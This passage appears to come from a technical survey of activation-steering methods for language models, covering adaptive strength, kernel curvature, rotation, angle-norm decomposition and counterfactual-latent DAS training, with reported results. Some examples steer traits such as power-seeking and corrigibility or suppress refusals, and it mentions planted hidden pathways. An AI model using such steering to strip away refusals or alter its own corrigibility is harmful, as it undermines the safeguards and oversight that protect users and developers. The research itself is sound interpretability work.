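A simpler method keeps the usual steering vector v and chooses its strength separately for each activation. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the desired behaviour. They use PCA to keep the main directions, which together account for 40% of the variance, and find the Mahalanobis distance ε that 95% of these activations stay within. They then choose the largest strength α for which

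D(PCA(h + αv)) ≤ ε

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in α, so no search is necessary. Suppose the natural activations vary along two directions, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each, v is (1, 0), and the limit is 2.5. An activation that starts at (−6, 1.5) and moves along v enters the allowed region at α = 4 and leaves it at α = 8, so the method sets α to 8. An activation that starts at (−6, 3) never enters the region, so the method sets α to 6, where the activation comes closest to it.

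Vogels and colleagues steer only at layers where v separates the two groups of prompts well. They compared the method with steering at two fixed strengths and with MERA, an earlier method that sets the strength using a linear classifier. The table averages their results over six models and three open-ended writing tasks. The first score is the share of unsuitable answers that steering corrects, and it is negative if steering makes the answers worse overall. Perplexity is lower when a language model gives the text a higher probability.

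| Method | Answers corrected | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.75 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.66 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.29 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.57 |

The adaptive method corrects far more answers than either fixed strength, but its text is slightly less plausible. In Gemma-2-2B, it steers more strongly than the fixed strength of 1, with an average strength over layers and positions of between 0.12 and 0.33, compared with 0.08. On the refusal task, where MERA's text broke down into repeated fragments, MERA's average strength was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for the adaptive method.

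Setting the limit from data and in fewer dimensions avoids the mistake of applying a threshold of 2 to activations with thousands of entries. But the limit doesn't restrict changes in the directions that PCA discarded, which hold 60% of the variance. The rule also moves an activation to the far edge of the region whenever the line crosses the region, which puts it farther from the mean than 95% of the natural activations used to set the limit. Each steered activation is acceptable on its own, but a natural set of activations wouldn't all lie on that edge.

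### Following curvature

If a concept has ordered values, such as the days of the week, researchers can steer along a curve fitted through the centroids of those values, as Wurgaft and colleagues do. Traits such as power-seeking have no obvious sequence of centroids. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead uses kernel PCA to look for curvature in the activations as a whole.

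A polynomial kernel of degree 2 has the same effect as adding products of entries, such as x₁² and x₁x₂, as extra coordinates. The circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 is curved in the original space, but its equation is linear in the new coordinates. A straight movement in those coordinates can therefore correspond to a curved path between activations. The method has four steps:

1. Map the activation h to a small number of kernel coordinates, φ(h).
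2. Add αz, where z is the direction from one class's mean to the other's in these coordinates.
3. Map the result back to an ordinary activation. No exact inverse exists, so this step is approximate.
4. Add back the part of h that the curved surface didn't capture.

The steered activation is thus

h̃ = φ⁻¹(φ(h) + αz) + [h − φ⁻¹(φ(h))]

At α = 0 this returns h exactly. But the last term also preserves any distance that h already had from the surface.

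Raval and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations from two patches of a sphere in 512-dimensional space. On strongly curved spheres, it moved activations about a third as far off the surface as straight steering did. The two methods performed similarly on nearly flat ones.

They then tested two small language models. In the table, the first four rows give the largest increase in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, in percentage points. The remaining rows give the increase in a judge's score out of 100 for open-ended answers.

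| | Llama 3.2 1B: Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B: straight | Phi-3.5-mini: Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini: straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
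| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball steering changes behaviour more than straight steering in seven of the eight comparisons on fixed answers, but in only three of the eight on open-ended ones. A larger change in behaviour can come from a less natural state. Curveball steering also varies how far it pushes each activation, so an advantage over straight steering may not come from the curvature.

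Later methods vary the same idea. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses kernels to adjust each activation according to its position relative to examples of the two behaviours. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) replaces the curve through labelled centroids with a surface that an autoencoder learns without labels.

### Rotating activations without changing their length

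Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. If we add a perpendicular vector of length 10 to an activation of length 10, the activation turns by 45 degrees and its length grows to 14.1. *Angular Steering* (2025) keeps the length fixed by rotating the activation within a plane that contains the steering direction. The part outside the plane stays the same and the part inside it keeps its length, so the total length doesn't change. *Selective Steering* (2026) proves that its own version of the rotation preserves length.

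Spherical Steering, as *Steering Geometry* (2026) describes it, rotates an activation only if it points far enough towards the opposite behaviour. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) derives both addition and rotation from the principle of moving towards states where the desired behaviour is more likely relative to the undesired one. This gives a fixed steering vector under suitable Gaussian distributions, because the best direction is then the same everywhere, and a rotation under a corresponding distribution on a sphere. Choosing between addition and rotation therefore involves an assumption about how natural activations are distributed.

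#### Angle and length in seven models

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether it is best to keep the length fixed. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They write an activation of length r as

x = r · (c·s + √(1 − c²)·v)

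where s is the steering direction, c is the cosine between x and s, and v is the direction of everything else in x. Both s and v have length 1. They then set the cosine to a target γ and multiply the length by β:

y = βr · (γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·v)

With β = 1, this is a rotation that preserves length.

The direction of an activation seems to carry the concept. Linear classifiers given only the directions were about as accurate as those given the full activations, while classifiers given only the lengths were close to chance. But length had a large effect on text quality when steering was strong. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while the task scores stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of one another. The researchers tested no β above 1.2, so the best value may be higher.

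Ordinary addition lengthens activations automatically, with no separate setting for length. For an activation with c = 0, adding along s until the cosine reaches 0.7 multiplies the length by 1/√(1 − 0.7²), or 1.40, and leaves the component perpendicular to s unchanged. Rotating to the same angle shrinks that component to 71% of its original length. At high γ, addition to a matched angle gave much lower perplexity than rotation and preserved more of the models' general knowledge. The choice matters less for mild steering, since at γ = 0.3 addition would lengthen this activation by only 5%.

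Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for the information that steering would otherwise crowd out. That could explain the advantage of addition, but it doesn't explain the effect of β well, because β scales the steered part and the rest equally, and layer normalisation removes this common factor before any later component receives the stream. However, β does change how far the later components' outputs can rotate the stream. An output of length 3 perpendicular to the stream rotates it by 16.7 degrees if the stream has length 10, but by only 14.0 degrees if it has length 12. The gain may therefore come from weakening the later layers' response to an unusual state, rather than from making the state less unusual.

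Preserving an activation's length isn't enough to keep text fluent. Restoring the original length after ordinary addition at a fixed strength barely changed the results, and another rotation that preserved length had much higher perplexity. Length is only one of thousands of degrees of freedom. At γ = 0.7, about half of the squared length lies along a single direction, so the activation may be highly unusual even if its length is natural.

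### Training patches to land near natural activations

Researchers can also discourage unnatural states while DAS is learning which directions to swap. Grant and colleagues do this with the counterfactual latent (CL) loss. Suppose a patched activation ĥ should stand for the value u of one variable and w of another. They take m natural activations with those two values and compute their centroid:

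h_CL = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_m) / m

The loss is

L_CL = ½ · ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ · cos(ĥ, h_CL)

The first term penalises distance from the centroid, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. They add this to the usual DAS loss, with a weight ε:

L = ε · L_CL + L_DAS

Training changes only the map that DAS uses to select directions, and the model's weights stay fixed. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance between patched and natural activations without making the patches less accurate. Few activations in the original dataset had exactly the right values, so the researchers generated a sequence with a suitable target for each patch.

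They also built artificial activations for ten classes arranged on a two-by-five grid, with added noise and 16 irrelevant dimensions. They trained a small classifier on these, then used the CL loss alone, restricted to the directions that DAS assigns to each variable. The distance along the two relevant dimensions was 0.032 with the ordinary loss and 0.007 with the CL loss, and accuracy was 99.7% and 99.9% respectively. The comparison somewhat favours the CL loss, because they kept the version with the smallest distance for that loss and the most accurate version for the ordinary one.

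To see whether smaller divergence has a practical benefit, Grant and colleagues split eight of the classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced group. They trained a classifier and a DAS map on each group and tested the map on the other. Maps trained with the CL loss transferred better. Across 30 training runs, divergence during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the other group. But these runs used three objectives (the ordinary loss, the CL loss and both together), so some of the correlation may reflect other differences between them.

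#### A centroid as the target

It may seem odd to make activations more natural by pulling them towards an average, since an average often isn't natural itself. The squared distance gives a partial justification:

average of ‖ĥ − hᵢ‖² = ‖ĥ − h_CL‖² + average of ‖hᵢ − h_CL‖²

Because the last term doesn't depend on the patch, the first term of the loss pulls the patched activation towards all m natural examples equally. The centroid is only a convenient way to compute that pull. DAS builds each patched activation from parts of two real runs, so the result usually can't equal the centroid.

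A lower loss is not always better, because a patched activation exactly at the centroid would lack nearly all the individual detail that natural activations contain.

If the natural activations form separate clusters, their centroid can be the wrong target. In the four-input network that Grant and colleagues use to illustrate hidden pathways, the CL loss would pull patches intended for class A towards a centroid that the network doesn't assign to class A. The nearest natural activation with the intended values would be a safer target here. Optimal ablation has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't limit how far the replacement can be from natural activations.

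Grant and colleagues stress that reducing divergence lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but doesn't rule it out.

### Fluency without natural states

Better fluency at the same strength is good evidence that an intervention disrupts the model less. Fluency also helps in interpreting the result, because a model that stops refusing requests and also stops writing coherent sentences may just be broken. If it answers fluently, its later layers have probably turned the altered state into an answer, though they could have done so through computations the model never uses on ordinary text.

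Producing fluent output doesn't require aiming for natural states either. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a network of about 98 million parameters to steer Gemma-2-2B. The network takes the activations and a written description of a concept, and moves each activation in three steps. The training rewards suitable text and keeps the directions for different concepts apart, but doesn't reward closeness to natural activations.

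On concepts absent from its training, the method scored 1.015 out of 2 on a combined measure of concept, fluency and instruction-following, compared with 0.762 for describing the concept in the prompt. With a larger network for Gemma-2-9B, fluency and instruction-following stayed high over an eightfold range of steering strengths. The learned paths start in a shared direction, then bend towards each concept. Useful steering can therefore follow a curve, but these results do not show that the curve follows natural activations.

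Closeness to natural activations is also weak evidence about which route an intervention takes through the model. Interventions that succeeded through the pathways Liu and Chen planted were usually closer to natural activations than those that succeeded through genuine pathways, so a method that favours small distances could favour the wrong route. Their penalty on unnatural activity in later layers addresses this problem more directly. A useful next experiment would apply Hidden-Pathway Contribution to the same interventions with and without denoising, at strengths that change the behaviour equally.
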